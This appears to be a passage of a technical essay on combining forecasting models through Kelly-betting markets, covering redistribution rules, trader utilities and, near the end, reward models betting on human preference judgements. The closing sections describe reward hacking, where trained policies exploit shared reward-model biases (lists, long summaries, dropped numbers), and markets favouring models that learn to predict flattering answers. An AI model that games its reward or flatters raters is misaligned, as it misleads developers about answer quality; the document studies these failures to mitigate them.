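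A learner with no list treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. Its regret grows like half the logarithm of the number of rounds, so its wealth relative to the informed trader's falls in proportion to 1 over the square root of the number of rounds. Every hundredfold increase in rounds divides that ratio by ten, and the learner's share goes to zero. This happens even though its regret per round also goes to zero, which machine learning researchers would call excellent. The market is still driving the learner out at round 10,000, when its forecasts are nearly perfect and it is losing about 0.00005 nats a round.

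Losing this trader doesn't harm the market price as long as the world stays the same. But as its wealth shrinks, the market is losing the one trader that didn't depend on a list of hypotheses, and a designer would want it back if the list turned out to be wrong.

A Bayesian whose list of hypotheses excludes the truth converges on the nearest one, as measured by relative entropy. This is the expected extra log loss per round from using that hypothesis instead of the truth. The loss recurs every round, so the Bayesian's regret grows linearly. In one of Easley and colleagues' simulations, the true chance is 70 percent and the nearest hypothesis on the Bayesian's list is 80 percent. The extra loss is 0.028 nats a round, enough to cut the Bayesian's wealth 17-fold every 100 rounds relative to a rival that knows the truth. The rival in the simulation had to find the right answer by trial and error.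 The Bayesian held half the money about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, then lost nearly all of it over the million rounds of the run.

How much this matters depends on the size of the error and the number of rounds. With an error of one percentage point, the Bayesian can fall behind by as little as 0.0002 nats a round, which adds up to one nat after 5,000 rounds. In a market with only a few hundred questions, such a hypothesis would do almost as well as a true one.

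Easley and colleagues also show that small random mistakes in updating can make a Bayesian learner perform badly even when the true model is among its hypotheses. In their model, the learner multiplies its accumulated log odds each round by a random factor, for example 1.1 or 0.9. When it overweights the old evidence, it underweights the new observation, and vice versa. These errors average to zero, but a round at 1.1 and a round at 0.9 together multiply the old evidence by 0.99, so its influence halves about every 138 rounds. The learner's beliefs therefore never settle, and its regret grows linearly.

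That result depends on the kind of mistake. If the learner added a random amount to its log odds each round, the accumulated error would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, while the evidence would grow in proportion to that number and eventually outweigh the error. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss, which may be slight for a learner that remembers several hundred rounds. A market updates its ledger by arithmetic, so the danger is to traders that revise their own beliefs, as a language model might.

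### When the better trader changes

Suppose traders A and B start with equal money, and A gains 0.1 nats a round on B for 100 rounds. The log of the ratio of A's money to B's is then 10, so B has about 0.0045 percent of the total. Then the world changes, and B gains 0.1 nats a round on A.

| Rounds since the change | B's share of the money |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045 percent |
| 50 | 0.67 percent |
| 80 | 12 percent |
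| 100 | 50 percent |
| 120 | 88 percent |
| 150 | 99.3 percent |

For most of the recovery, the price is still close to A's forecast. B needs 100 rounds to catch up because A led for 100 rounds, and if A had led for 1,000, B would need 1,000. The market therefore reacts more slowly when one model has been successful for a long time.

The bound does not reflect this. After 200 rounds, A and B have the same total loss and equal money again, so the market's total loss exactly equals that of each model. A forecaster who copied A and then switched to B would have lost 10 nats less.

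If the ledger rounds balances down to whole cents, B will have nothing left by about the time the world changes, and it will never recover. Waxman and colleagues warn of the same failure in computers, which round very small weights to zero. Storing the logarithm of each balance avoids this.

Easley and colleagues prove that a single change can make a Bayesian lose an amount proportional to the length of the game. In their example, the chance of an outcome falls from 75 to 25 percent after two thirds of T rounds, and the Bayesian's hypotheses include both values. They show a loss of more than T/23 nats, but the actual loss is about T/5.5, because the Bayesian still believes the old value when the game ends and loses 0.55 nats in each round after the change.

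A hypothesis that matters only in rare situations has this problem permanently. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth in a market and bet on whether software patches contain hidden faults. The specialist is good at detecting a kind of memory error that one patch in a thousand could contain. On each ordinary patch, it does 0.01 nats worse than the generalist. After 999 of these, it is about 10 nats behind, and its share is about as small as B's was.

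When the rare patch arrives, the specialist gives a fault a 90 percent chance and the generalist gives it 1 percent. The market price is 0.01, and the patch does have a fault, so the market loses 4.6 nats. The specialist's money grows about 90-fold, to 0.4 percent of the total, but it loses another 10 nats over the next thousand patches. Its gain of 4.5 nats per rare patch never makes up for its losses on the ordinary ones. This is fair by the market's own measure, because the specialist is the worse forecaster overall. But the developers needed the generalist's forecasts on ordinary patches and the specialist's on the rare one, and no single trader offered both.

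### Keeping losing traders solvent

The simplest repair is a small tax on wealth, called fixed-share updating, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in the 1990s. After each settlement, every trader pays a fraction of its wealth into a pool, which is then divided equally among all traders. Koolen and de Rooij show that this is still Bayesian updating, but over sequences of traders instead of single traders. The tax rate is the prior probability that the best trader changes after any given settlement.

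With a tax of 1 percent, B's share in the first example never falls below about 5 percent, and B draws level about 24 rounds after the change instead of 100. In return, the market always leaves some money with a trader that is doing badly. For k traders and a run that splits into m stretches with a different best trader in each, the excess over a forecaster who switches at the right moments is at most

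m ln k − (m − 1) ln α − (t − m) ln(1 − α),

where α is the tax rate and t the number of rounds. The last term is the one to watch, since it grows by about α nats every round even if nothing ever changes.

Suppose A leads for 1,000 rounds and B for the next 1,000, again by 0.1 nats a round.

| Rule | Loss beyond a forecaster who switches at the right moment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Kelly market | 100 nats |
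| Tax of 1 percent a round | at most 26 nats |
| Tax of 0.05 percent, the best rate in hindsight | at most 10 nats |
| Tax of 1/t in round t | at most 16 nats |

Nobody knows the best rate beforehand. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, analyse a rate that falls as 1/t, which needs no tuning and comes fairly close to the best. Simulations by Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount also makes a market give less weight to older evidence.

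If the lead keeps passing among the same few traders, paying every trader equally wastes money on the others. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) addresses this case with a rule that, in market terms, pays traders in proportion to the shares they held in the past. A trader that was once rich therefore keeps enough money to regain the lead quickly.

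Easley and colleagues propose a regularised update, which adds 1/t² to every share after round t and then rescales the shares to sum to 1. The additions shrink fast enough that their total is finite, and if the world never changes, the regret stays below a constant with high probability. If the world does change, the regret grows in proportion to the number of stretches without a change times the logarithm of the number of rounds. After A has led for 100 rounds, B needs about 60 rounds to draw level instead of 100. After A has led for 1,000 rounds, B needs about 110 instead of 1,000.

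When nothing changes, even the 1/t tax adds at most ln t nats, or 7.6 nats over 2,000 rounds. So the constant matters less to a designer who only wants a good price than to an investor who would otherwise lose to a perfect Bayesian.

All these rules move money outside the bets, but a tax fixed in advance is easier to defend than topping up a bankrupt model, because it corresponds to a prior belief that the world may change. The tax still gives money to traders that have never been useful, and this cost is significant when there are many of them.

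### A fallback when the list is wrong

Redistribution helps only if some trader is right after the change. Easley and colleagues offer a switching rule for a list that leaves out the truth. The forecaster follows the Bayesian while running a second learner, which needs no list and whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The forecaster also keeps a running total of how far the Bayesian has fallen behind, and switches permanently to the second learner when the total crosses a threshold.

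The threshold has to be high enough that bad luck rarely sets it off. Easley and colleagues set it so that a Bayesian with the true model on its list has at most a 1 in T chance of a false switch over T rounds. This makes the rule very slow to switch. In the coin market with A and B, over a planned 10,000 tosses, it would switch only after roughly 3,000 tosses and a loss of about 650 nats.

A Kelly market can do the same job with much less added loss. If the Bayesian and the second learner each start with half the money and bet against each other, the market's total log loss stays within ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of the better learner's, with no threshold to choose. If the Bayesian is right, the market's regret stays constant apart from that 0.69. Waxman and colleagues likewise show that a forecaster can choose between Bayesian averaging and stacking as data arrive, with only a constant added loss.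 So a designer who suspects that every model on the list is wrong should probably add a stacked blend as another trader.

### Traders that may abstain

The patch specialist needs to be able to abstain on ordinary patches. Researchers call such forecasters "specialists" or "sleeping experts". *Putting Bayes to sleep*, by Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, explains the method, which treats a sleeping expert as if it agreed with the combined forecast. The only combined forecast consistent with this rule is the weighted average of the awake experts' forecasts.

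A sleeping trader is treated as agreeing with the market price, so it places no bet and keeps its share of the wealth while the others bet among themselves.

If the specialist doesn't bet on the 999 ordinary patches, it still has half the money when the rare one arrives. The price of a fault is then 0.455 instead of 0.01, and the market loses 0.79 nats instead of 4.6. The proof of the bound still works, because a trader's share changes only in rounds when it bets. Over those rounds, which need not be listed in advance, the market loses at most ln(1/w_i) more than trader i does.

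The same device lets new models join. Mourtada and Maillard treat a newcomer as an expert that has been asleep since the start. A market that began with 100 equally funded traders might give a newcomer 1/101 of the money, taken from the others in proportion to their holdings. From then on, the market loses at most ln 101, or about 4.6 nats, more than the newcomer, however long the others have been betting. This is probably the most useful of the repairs for a market of AI models, because better models appear every few months and would otherwise have to overcome years of other traders' winnings.

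Abstention also has drawbacks. The specialist must identify the cases it can predict well, and if it abstains on those, its knowledge never affects the price. A trader that got lucky early can also stop betting and keep its influence for as long as it abstains. And when only one trader is betting, the formula sets the price to that trader's probability, however poor its record.

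## Traders who do not maximise log wealth

The results so far depend on traders sizing their bets by the Kelly rule. A bolder or more timid trader with the same beliefs bets different amounts, which changes the price and how money moves afterwards. For example, suppose a market has two traders with 100 dollars each, an optimist who gives an event a probability of 0.9 and a pessimist who gives it 0.3.

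If both have log utility, the price is 0.60, the average of their beliefs. The optimist stakes 75 dollars, the pessimist stakes 50, and each buys 125 contracts. If the event occurs, the optimist finishes with 150 dollars and the pessimist with 50. If it doesn't, the optimist has 25 and the pessimist 175. Their final wealth is in the same ratio as the probabilities they gave to the outcome, 0.9 to 0.3 in the first case and 0.1 to 0.7 in the second, as Bayes' rule requires.

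### Exponential utility

A trader with exponential utility values a wealth of W at −exp(−aW), where a is its aversion to risk. An extra x dollars multiplies this value by exp(−ax) whatever W is, so the trader bets the same amount whether it is rich or poor. Suppose it buys n contracts at price q. Leaving out a constant factor, its expected utility is

−p exp(−an(1 − q)) − (1 − p) exp(anq).

The slope in n is zero when p(1 − q) exp(−an(1 − q)) = (1 − p)q exp(anq). Taking logarithms gives

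n = (1/a) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))].

The order is therefore proportional to the gap between the trader's log odds and the log odds of the price. If both traders have the same a, their orders cancel only when the log odds of the price are the average of their own. The optimist's odds are 9 and the pessimist's are 3/7, so the price has odds of √(9 × 3/7) ≈ 1.96, a probability of 0.66.

Storkey reaches the same price by taking the geometric mean of the traders' probabilities for each outcome and rescaling the means to sum to one. Here the means are 0.52 for the event and 0.26 against it. Statisticians call this a logarithmic opinion pool, where an opinion pool is any formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. The log-utility price is a linear pool. The geometric price is higher than the linear one in this market because it averages the traders' log odds, and 0.9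 is further from even odds on that scale than 0.3 is.

Suppose a is 0.01 per dollar, which makes a trader with 100 dollars about as wary of small bets as a Kelly bettor. Each trader then buys 152 contracts. If the event occurs, the optimist has 151 dollars and the pessimist has 49, which happens to be close to the split under Bayes' rule. If it doesn't, the pessimist has 201 dollars and the optimist owes 87 cents, whereas under Bayes' rule the optimist would have 25 dollars. Doubling a halves every bet, so the ratio of their wealth afterwards depends on a as well as on their beliefs.

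The bigger problem is that money has no effect on the next price. If the same two traders disagree in the same way tomorrow, the price is 0.66 again, whoever won today, so the market never shifts influence towards the better forecaster. The price also depends on how many accounts a trader uses. If the optimist enters as two accounts of 50 dollars, it rises to 0.77. A trader certain that the event won't happen sells without limit, which forces the price to zero however many others disagree. By contrast, in a log-utility market, a trader with 1 percent of the money can lower the price by at most one percentage point.

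One strength of geometric pools is that they can combine separate pieces of evidence. Storkey describes "niche" traders, who form their beliefs by starting from the market price and adjusting it for what they know. Suppose one trader thinks a software patch is as likely to be right as wrong, and two niche traders each have evidence that doubles the odds that it is right. With exponential utility, the market price is 0.80, or odds of four to one, which is correct if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Storkey warns that niche traders take on risk based on other traders' opinions.

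### Staking everything

A risk-neutral trader maximises its expected wealth. Each dollar it stakes on "yes" has an expected profit of p/q − 1, however many dollars it has already staked, so it stakes everything if p is above q. The optimist puts 100 dollars on "yes" and the pessimist puts 100 on "no", so the price must be 0.50 for them to buy equal numbers of contracts. If the event occurs, the optimist has 200 dollars and the pessimist has nothing, whereas Bayes' rule would have left the pessimist with 50. The price and the final wealth of each trader would be the same if their beliefs were 0.51 and 0.49.

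Storkey describes the price in a larger market of this kind as the wealth-weighted median of the traders' beliefs. This is correct only when the price is one half. In general, the market clears at the price q where traders with beliefs above q hold a fraction q of the money, because a "yes" contract costs q and a "no" contract costs 1 − q. For example, if three traders have $100 each and beliefs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the market clears at 0.70. At the median, 0.80, the most pessimistic trader could buy 500 "no" contracts, while the other two could buy only 250 "yes" contracts between them. Kets and colleagues note that the clearing price can be far from the average belief.

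### Reading beliefs from bets

One part of the Bayesian result holds for any betting rule. A trader that puts a fraction b of its wealth w on the outcome that occurs, at a price q, finishes with wb/q. This is Bayes' rule with the trader's bet in place of its belief. Wealth therefore always changes as though the fraction each trader bets on an outcome were its probability for that outcome. A risk-neutral trader bets as though it were certain. The exponential optimist ended up in debt because it bet as though the event had a probability of 100.3 percent.

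The bound on log loss also carries over as long as no trader bets more than it has, but it compares the market with each trader's bets instead of that trader's beliefs. A trader with good beliefs can still lose wealth by betting badly.

### Fractional Kelly

Fractional Kelly betting, which means staking a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount, is less risky than full Kelly. Beygelzimer and colleagues found another reason for it. The stake is λ(p − q)/(1 − q), which is exactly the full Kelly stake of a trader whose belief is

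p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q.

A fractional Kelly trader thus bets as though it had moved its belief part of the way towards the price. A Bayesian argument supports this. Under standard assumptions, a trader that formed its belief from 20 trials and thinks the rest of the market has seen 80 should give its own belief a weight of 20/100 and set λ to 0.2.

Trader i orders λ_i w_i(p_i − q)/(q(1 − q)) contracts. Setting the sum of the orders to zero gives the price:

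q = Σ λ_i w_i p_i / Σ λ_i w_i.

If the optimist and the pessimist both stake half the Kelly amount, the price stays at 0.60. After the event they hold 125 and 75 dollars, a ratio of five to three instead of the three to one that full Kelly stakes would give. If only the pessimist halves its stakes, the price rises to 0.70, so a trader that stakes a larger fraction of the Kelly amount has more influence on the price, whether or not its forecasts are more accurate.

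Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders with λ at 0.2, betting on an event with a one-half chance. Over 150 rounds, the price fluctuated much more than the event's overall frequency. It closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each outcome's weight is multiplied by 0.96 every round and so halves in 17 rounds. The researchers chose 0.96 by hand to fit the curve. Such a discounted frequency typically misses the true chance by about 0.07 and does not improve with more rounds, while the ordinary frequency misses by about 0.04 after 150 rounds and keeps getting closer. The price kept fluctuating because wealth remained spread out, so recent outcomes could still shift much of the influence over the price between traders.

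They also suggest that a trader learn its own λ by treating itself and the market as two experts. This amounts to setting aside half its wealth and betting the other half by the full Kelly rule. Its λ is then the share of its total wealth that is not set aside, which grows when its bets succeed and shrinks when they fail. The trader can never lose more than half its starting wealth. This looks like a sensible default for a new model with no record.

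### Isoelastic utility

A wider family contains log utility as one case. Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, study traders with utility

U(W) = (W^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η),

where η is above zero and a higher η means more caution. As η approaches 1, this becomes the logarithm, and as it approaches 0, the trader becomes risk-neutral. Isoelastic traders bet a fraction of their wealth that doesn't depend on how rich they are, so their winnings still give them influence, unlike those of exponential traders. Splitting one trader into two with half the money each leaves the price unchanged.

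If all traders have the same η, the price of outcome k is

q_k = [Σ V_i p_ik^(1/η)]^η,

where V_i is the trader's wealth divided by a factor that makes its budget balance. With η at 2, the formula takes square roots of the probabilities, averages them and squares the result. For the optimist and the pessimist, (√0.9 + √0.3)² is 2.24 and (√0.1 + √0.7)² is 1.33, so the price is 2.24/3.57, or 0.63. After the event, they hold 127 and 73 dollars. That ratio is the square root of three, as though the market had counted half an observation.

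| Traders | Price | Dollars if the event occurs (optimist, pessimist) | Dollars if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.50 | 200, 0 | 0, 200 |
| Isoelastic, η = 1/2 | 0.56 | 177, 23 | 3, 197 |
| Log utility (η = 1) | 0.60 | 150, 50 | 25, 175 |
| Half Kelly | 0.60 | 125, 75 | 62.50, 137.50 |
| Isoelastic, η = 2 | 0.63 | 127, 73 | 55, 145 |
| Exponential, a = 0.01 | 0.66 | 151, 49 | −1, 201 |

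As η grows, the bets shrink and the price approaches a geometric mean weighted by wealth, which for these two traders is again 0.66.

Storkey and colleagues tested the isoelastic family on seven standard classification datasets. They used random forests, which are sets of decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data, whose forecasts are averaged. Each of a forest's 20 trees became a trader with a random η above 1, averaging 4. Over 30 random splits of the data, the market had a lower average log loss than the forest on every dataset. The total gap was 1.1 nats on the smallest dataset, which had about 70 test cases, and 190 nats on the largest, a letter-recognition task, or roughly 0.18 nats per letter. The isoelastic markets also beat log-utility markets throughout. On one dataset, drawing η at random worked about as well as using the best single η, chosen with hindsight.

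These results support the averaging formula more than learning through bets. The trees from one forest are about equally good, and on the letters, changing the utility helped more than moving money between traders. The traders also bet on all the training cases at once, dividing their money equally among them. Under that rule, wealth shares follow the usual calculation for fitting mixture weights, which is meant to produce a good blend rather than pick a single winner. A price that emphasises agreement probably helps here because an average of many trees tends to be underconfident.

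### When non-Bayesian prices beat Bayes' rule

Massari studies how well such prices forecast in the long run. He rescales a market's prices to sum to 1 and calls the resulting forecasts "price probabilities". He assumes that traders are equally patient, that they never give zero probability to something possible, and that the value they place on an extra dollar grows without limit as their wealth approaches zero. Isoelastic traders satisfy that last condition, but exponential traders don't.

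If one trader knows the true probabilities, every price in this class converges to the truth exponentially fast, regardless of the traders' utilities. The total log loss stays within a constant of the loss from Bayes' rule. In that case, departing from log utility removes only the Bayesian interpretation.

When every trader is wrong, how the price compares with Bayes' rule depends on η. If η is above 1 for all traders, the price never does worse than Bayes' rule by more than a constant, and on some sequences its advantage grows without limit. If η is below 1 for all of them, the reverse holds. The difference appears only when the Bayesian mixture never settles on a single trader, as happens when the truth lies between two of them.

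In Massari's example, two traders start with equal wealth. One always gives outcome A a probability of 1/3 and the other always gives it 2/3, while the outcomes alternate A, B, A, B. In odd rounds the traders have equal wealth, so the price of A is 0.5. In even rounds the trader who favours A has just won, so the price is too high, at 0.556 with log utility, 0.529 with η = 2, and 0.667 as η approaches 0. Over 1,000 rounds, the log losses total 752, 723 and 896 nats respectively, compared with 693 for always predicting 0.5. Log utility corresponds to Bayes' rule, so the more cautious traders with η = 2 remove about half of the Bayesian loss above 693 nats, or about 0.03 nats a round.

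Massari's traders also choose how much to spend now and how much to carry forward, so the prices of claims on tomorrow's outcomes needn't sum to 1. With η at 2, they sum to about 0.97 in this example after a correction for impatience. The gain comes from rescaling them to sum to 1, which raises the forecast for every outcome by about 3 percent, including the one that occurs. The theorem therefore doesn't transfer directly to a ledger in which models place separate bets on each question, although the lesson about moving money slowly probably does.

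The rescaled price is also no longer an average of the traders' probabilities. Suppose two equally rich traders bet on three outcomes. One gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, and the other gives them 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. When η is 2, the market's forecast for the first outcome is 0.21, whereas any Bayesian mixture of the two traders would give 0.20.

### Small bets and surviving traders

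Kets and colleagues studied the same question by varying bet sizes. In their main simulation, one trader gives an event a probability of 0.3, another gives it 0.8, and the true probability is 0.6 in every round. With full Kelly betting, the 0.8 trader ends up with all the money and the price goes to 0.8. The expected log loss of that price is about 0.10 nats a round higher than that of the true probability. When both traders stake 1 percent of the Kelly amount, both survive and the price averages about 0.6.

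The price tends to move towards the true probability because traders who overpay lose money on average. When the price is too high, wealth drifts from buyers to sellers and the price falls. When it is too low, wealth drifts to buyers and the price rises. With tiny bets, this drift is the main influence on wealth. Kets and colleagues conjectured that as the fraction shrinks to zero, the average price approaches the true probability, provided that this probability lies between the traders' beliefs. They proved that if both beliefs are on the same side of the true probability, the trader with the nearer belief ends up with all the wealth, regardless of the fraction.

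Later work weakened the claim about accuracy. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016) solved the two-trader model analytically in *Far from the Madding Crowd*. Both traders survive if each one's wealth tends to grow relative to the other's when the other holds nearly all the money. If the traders believe an event's probability is 0.3 and 0.8 respectively, and the true probability is 0.6, both survive when they stake less than about 85 percent of the Kelly amount. When both survive, the price never settles and keeps returning arbitrarily close to each trader's belief. Its long-run average generally differs from the true probability, and can be further from it than one trader's belief is. Bottazzi and Giachini also found that traders make the price less accurate if they adjust their beliefs to past prices.

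Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021), in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, traced errors in the original simulations to how many early rounds were discarded. Kets and colleagues had run each market for 100,000 rounds and averaged over the last 10,000. They had misjudged when the effect of the starting balances wears off, so in some cases they were wrong about how many traders survived and how the price behaved. Small bets preserve useful disagreement, but they don't in general bring the price to the truth.

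### Does the order of trading matter?

In all these examples, the traders submit their orders together. Many real markets instead use a market maker, a mechanism that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade, and traders come to it one at a time. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proves that the price in such a market converges if the traders are risk-averse and each keeps returning. The traders' utilities determine whether the final price depends on the order in which they trade.

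With exponential utility, the final price is a geometric mean of everyone's beliefs, including the belief built into the market maker, and less risk-averse participants get more weight. If a market maker that starts at 0.50 has the same risk aversion as the optimist and the pessimist, the price ends at 0.61 instead of 0.66. Yu and colleagues extend the result to some traders who judge a bet by a convex risk measure, a score that falls by one dollar for each sure dollar the trader gains and never penalises diversification. In both cases wealth doesn't affect bets, so the final price doesn't depend on who traded early at a good price. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (Hu and Storkey, 2014) shows that when traders use risk measures, every trade reduces a single shared total, the sum of their risks and the market maker's cost. If that total has only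 one minimum, every order of trading that converges leads there.

With isoelastic utility, the final price can depend on the order in which traders trade, because a trader who gets a good price early becomes richer, and wealth affects the price. In a three-outcome example from Yu and colleagues, with two traders and η at 0.3, the final price of the first outcome is 0.445 or 0.480, depending on who trades first. With η at 0.5, the difference is below 0.001. The effect also shrinks as the number of traders grows, provided that they arrive at random and their beliefs and balances are drawn independently. Risk-neutral traders with no limit on their stakes never reach a final price, because each moves the price to its own belief. The optimist and the pessimist would move it back and forth between 0.9 and 0.3.

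### What each departure costs

Betting more boldly than the Kelly rule makes the price less accurate. It removes traders for being unlucky, and it makes the price overreact when the true probability lies between the traders' beliefs. Exponential utility reduces accuracy when traders differ in skill, because their past success doesn't affect their influence on the price. If they are equally skilled and have separate evidence, the geometric price that exponential utility produces may well be the better forecast.

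The main drawback of betting more cautiously is that a trader's wealth share no longer equals the credence a Bayesian would give that trader. The market also takes longer to identify a trader who is right. If the event has a 90 percent chance, the log-utility market moves money from the pessimist to the optimist at 0.79 nats a round. With half Kelly, the rate is 0.38 at first and falls to 0.23 once the optimist has nearly all the money. The benefit of cautious betting is that the market does better when no trader is right.

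A mixture of betting styles is harder to defend than a single cautious style shared by all traders. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a Kelly bettor will eventually dominate traders whose log loss is the same or worse. But it may also take money from a better forecaster that bets badly, which makes the price less accurate. They suggest offering Kelly betting as an explicit option. A designer of a market of models can go further by having each model report only a probability and having the ledger place every model's bets at the same fraction.

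## Letting reward models bet on human judgements

A ledger that places bets for its models needs a probability from each one, but a reward model gives only a score. It might score one answer 3.1 and another 1.1, on a scale that has no meaning outside that model. A bet on the scores could not be settled, because no event reveals an answer's true score. But a bet on which of the two answers a person will pick can be settled by having someone read both and choose.

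### From scores to probabilities

Developers train most reward models on such choices, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising log loss. A reward model is therefore already a forecaster, and log loss is the penalty that fits Kelly betting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a reward model's output as, in effect, the probability that people will choose an answer.

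The market can then sell a contract that pays 1 dollar if the next human rater prefers A. Suppose two reward models hold 100 dollars each. Their score differences are 2.0 and −0.5, which the formula converts to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.38. The price is the average of the two, 0.63. At that price the first model stakes 68 dollars on A and the second stakes 40 on B, and each gets 108 contracts. Their shares of the money become 0.70 and 0.30 if the rater prefers A, or 0.16 and 0.84 if the rater prefers B.

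Averaging the scores instead gives a difference of 0.75, or a probability of 0.68. A score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so this probability is the geometric price that equally risk-averse traders with exponential utility would reach.

Betting on comparisons also avoids a problem with combining reward models' scores directly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Two reward models can therefore agree about every comparison even though one scores an answer 2 and the other scores it 40. Taking the median or minimum of several models' scores is then meaningless, and Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a training term that pulls the scores towards zero. In the market, each model's bet depends only on the difference between its scores for two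 answers, so the constant cancels.

To train or steer another model with the price, a developer needs a number for each individual answer. One option is to compare every answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt and use the price of "people prefer this answer to the reference" as the reward.

### One absurd score

Suppose ten reward models have equal wealth. Nine of them score answer A one point below the reference, which means a probability of 0.27. The tenth is faulty and scores it 50 points above. The average difference is 4.1 points, so averaging the scores gives A a probability of 0.98. The market price is the average of the models' probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.34.

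Because the price is a wealth-weighted average of probabilities, no change in a trader's scores can move it by more than that trader's wealth share. An average of scores has no such limit. In this example, the tenth model outweighs the other nine whenever its score difference is above 9.

This is a real advantage, but most of it comes from converting scores to probabilities before averaging them, which gives the same cap with fixed weights and no betting. The market only makes the weights depend on past accuracy, so a model that often produces absurd scores soon has little influence.

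The cap also protects less than it seems to when a developer picks the best of many answers. Suppose nine models give answers A and B chances of 0.60 and 0.55 of beating the reference, and a tenth model, with a tenth of the money, gives them 0 and 1. The prices are then 0.54 and 0.595, so B wins. A model with that share can decide any close comparison, and a search through thousands of answers produces many of them.

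### What human raters pay for

Raters often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites agreement rates of about 63 percent between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73 percent among OpenAI's labellers. If every pair of answers were equally contentious, 73 percent agreement would mean that 84 percent of raters prefer the more popular answer. No reward model could then predict the next rater's choice more than 84 percent of the time, or get its average log loss below 0.44 nats.

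Under these conditions, an overconfident reward model can do worse than a trader that answers 0.5 to everything. A model that always picks the more popular answer, but with a score difference of 4.6, gives that answer a probability of 99 percent. Its log loss is 0.75 nats, compared with 0.69 for the trader that always answers 0.5. Halving all its scores would reduce the loss to 0.47. So a designer should probably enter each reward model several times, with its scores multiplied by 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the market will shift money towards the copy that predicts best. Splitting one model's money equally among three copies adds at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats, to the total loss over the whole run, compared with giving it all to the best copy.

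Real reward models have this fault on some kinds of question. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the log loss of seven reward models and ensembles on a standard benchmark of answer pairs. Overall, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 0.49 nats, and the average of five such models scored 0.47. On hard chat questions, all seven scored above 1.0. A trader that always answered 0.5 would double its money relative to the ordinary model about every two hard questions, but lose that gain on the easy ones. As with the patch specialist, letting traders abstain would help, and so would a separate balance for each kind of question.

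A bigger problem is that the market rewards traders for predicting the rater, and the rater can be wrong. Suppose answer A is correct, answer B is wrong but flattering, and 70 percent of raters choose B. One trader gives A a 0.9 chance of being preferred because A is the better answer. Another gives it 0.3 because it has learned what raters like. The second trader gains an average of 1.03 nats per comparison on the first, so after ten comparisons its wealth relative to the first trader's has typically grown about 30,000-fold. This is a correct Bayesian update, but it confirms a hypothesis about raters, so a developer who treats the price as a measure of quality will train a model to flatter. The only remedy within the market is to use more careful raters who have more time and a way to check facts.

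### Training a model against the price

A policy, the model being trained to write answers, can raise its reward by answering better or by reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the reward model. Traders earn their wealth on comparisons that have already been labelled, while training pushes the policy towards answers unlike those. A trader's past success, which determines its weight, may therefore be a poor guide to how accurately it scores the new answers.

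Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 performed almost identically on ordinary held-out comparisons. The largest models' accuracy on a summarising task averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time, and the disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of them. A market settled on the ordinary comparisons would have had little basis for favouring any of the 25.

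Combining five models helped. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on the summarising task with the best-of-many method, counting how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the untuned policy.

| Reward used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3 percent |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3 percent |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90 percent |

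Some reward hacks worked on every ensemble because they worked on all its members. Policies trained to write helpful replies wrote about 50 percent of them as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Policies rewarded for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long, and those rewarded for factual accuracy left out the numbers.

Lists appeared in about 8 percent of both the answers that people preferred and those they rejected. A reward model that overrated lists would therefore have lost almost no money, so the market would not have revealed the bias before the policy exploited it. And if every trader overrates an answer, the price is too high as well, since it can never be lower than the lowest trader's probability.

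Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching theorem. They draw n reward models independently from some distribution, for instance by retraining with new seeds, and optimise a policy against their average score. As n grows, the policy's true quality converges to that of a policy optimised against the distribution's mean, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the individual errors cancel out on average, the mean is the true reward and the ensemble fixes reward hacking in the limit. If the models share a bias, the mean contains it, and adding models only brings the policy closer to the one the biased reward would produce.

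A given error does more damage the harder the developer optimises. The standard setup penalises the policy, with strength λ, for moving away from the original model. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the answer's probability relative to accurately scored answers is therefore too high by a factor of e^(1/λ), which is 2.7 when λ is 1 and 55 when λ is 1/4.

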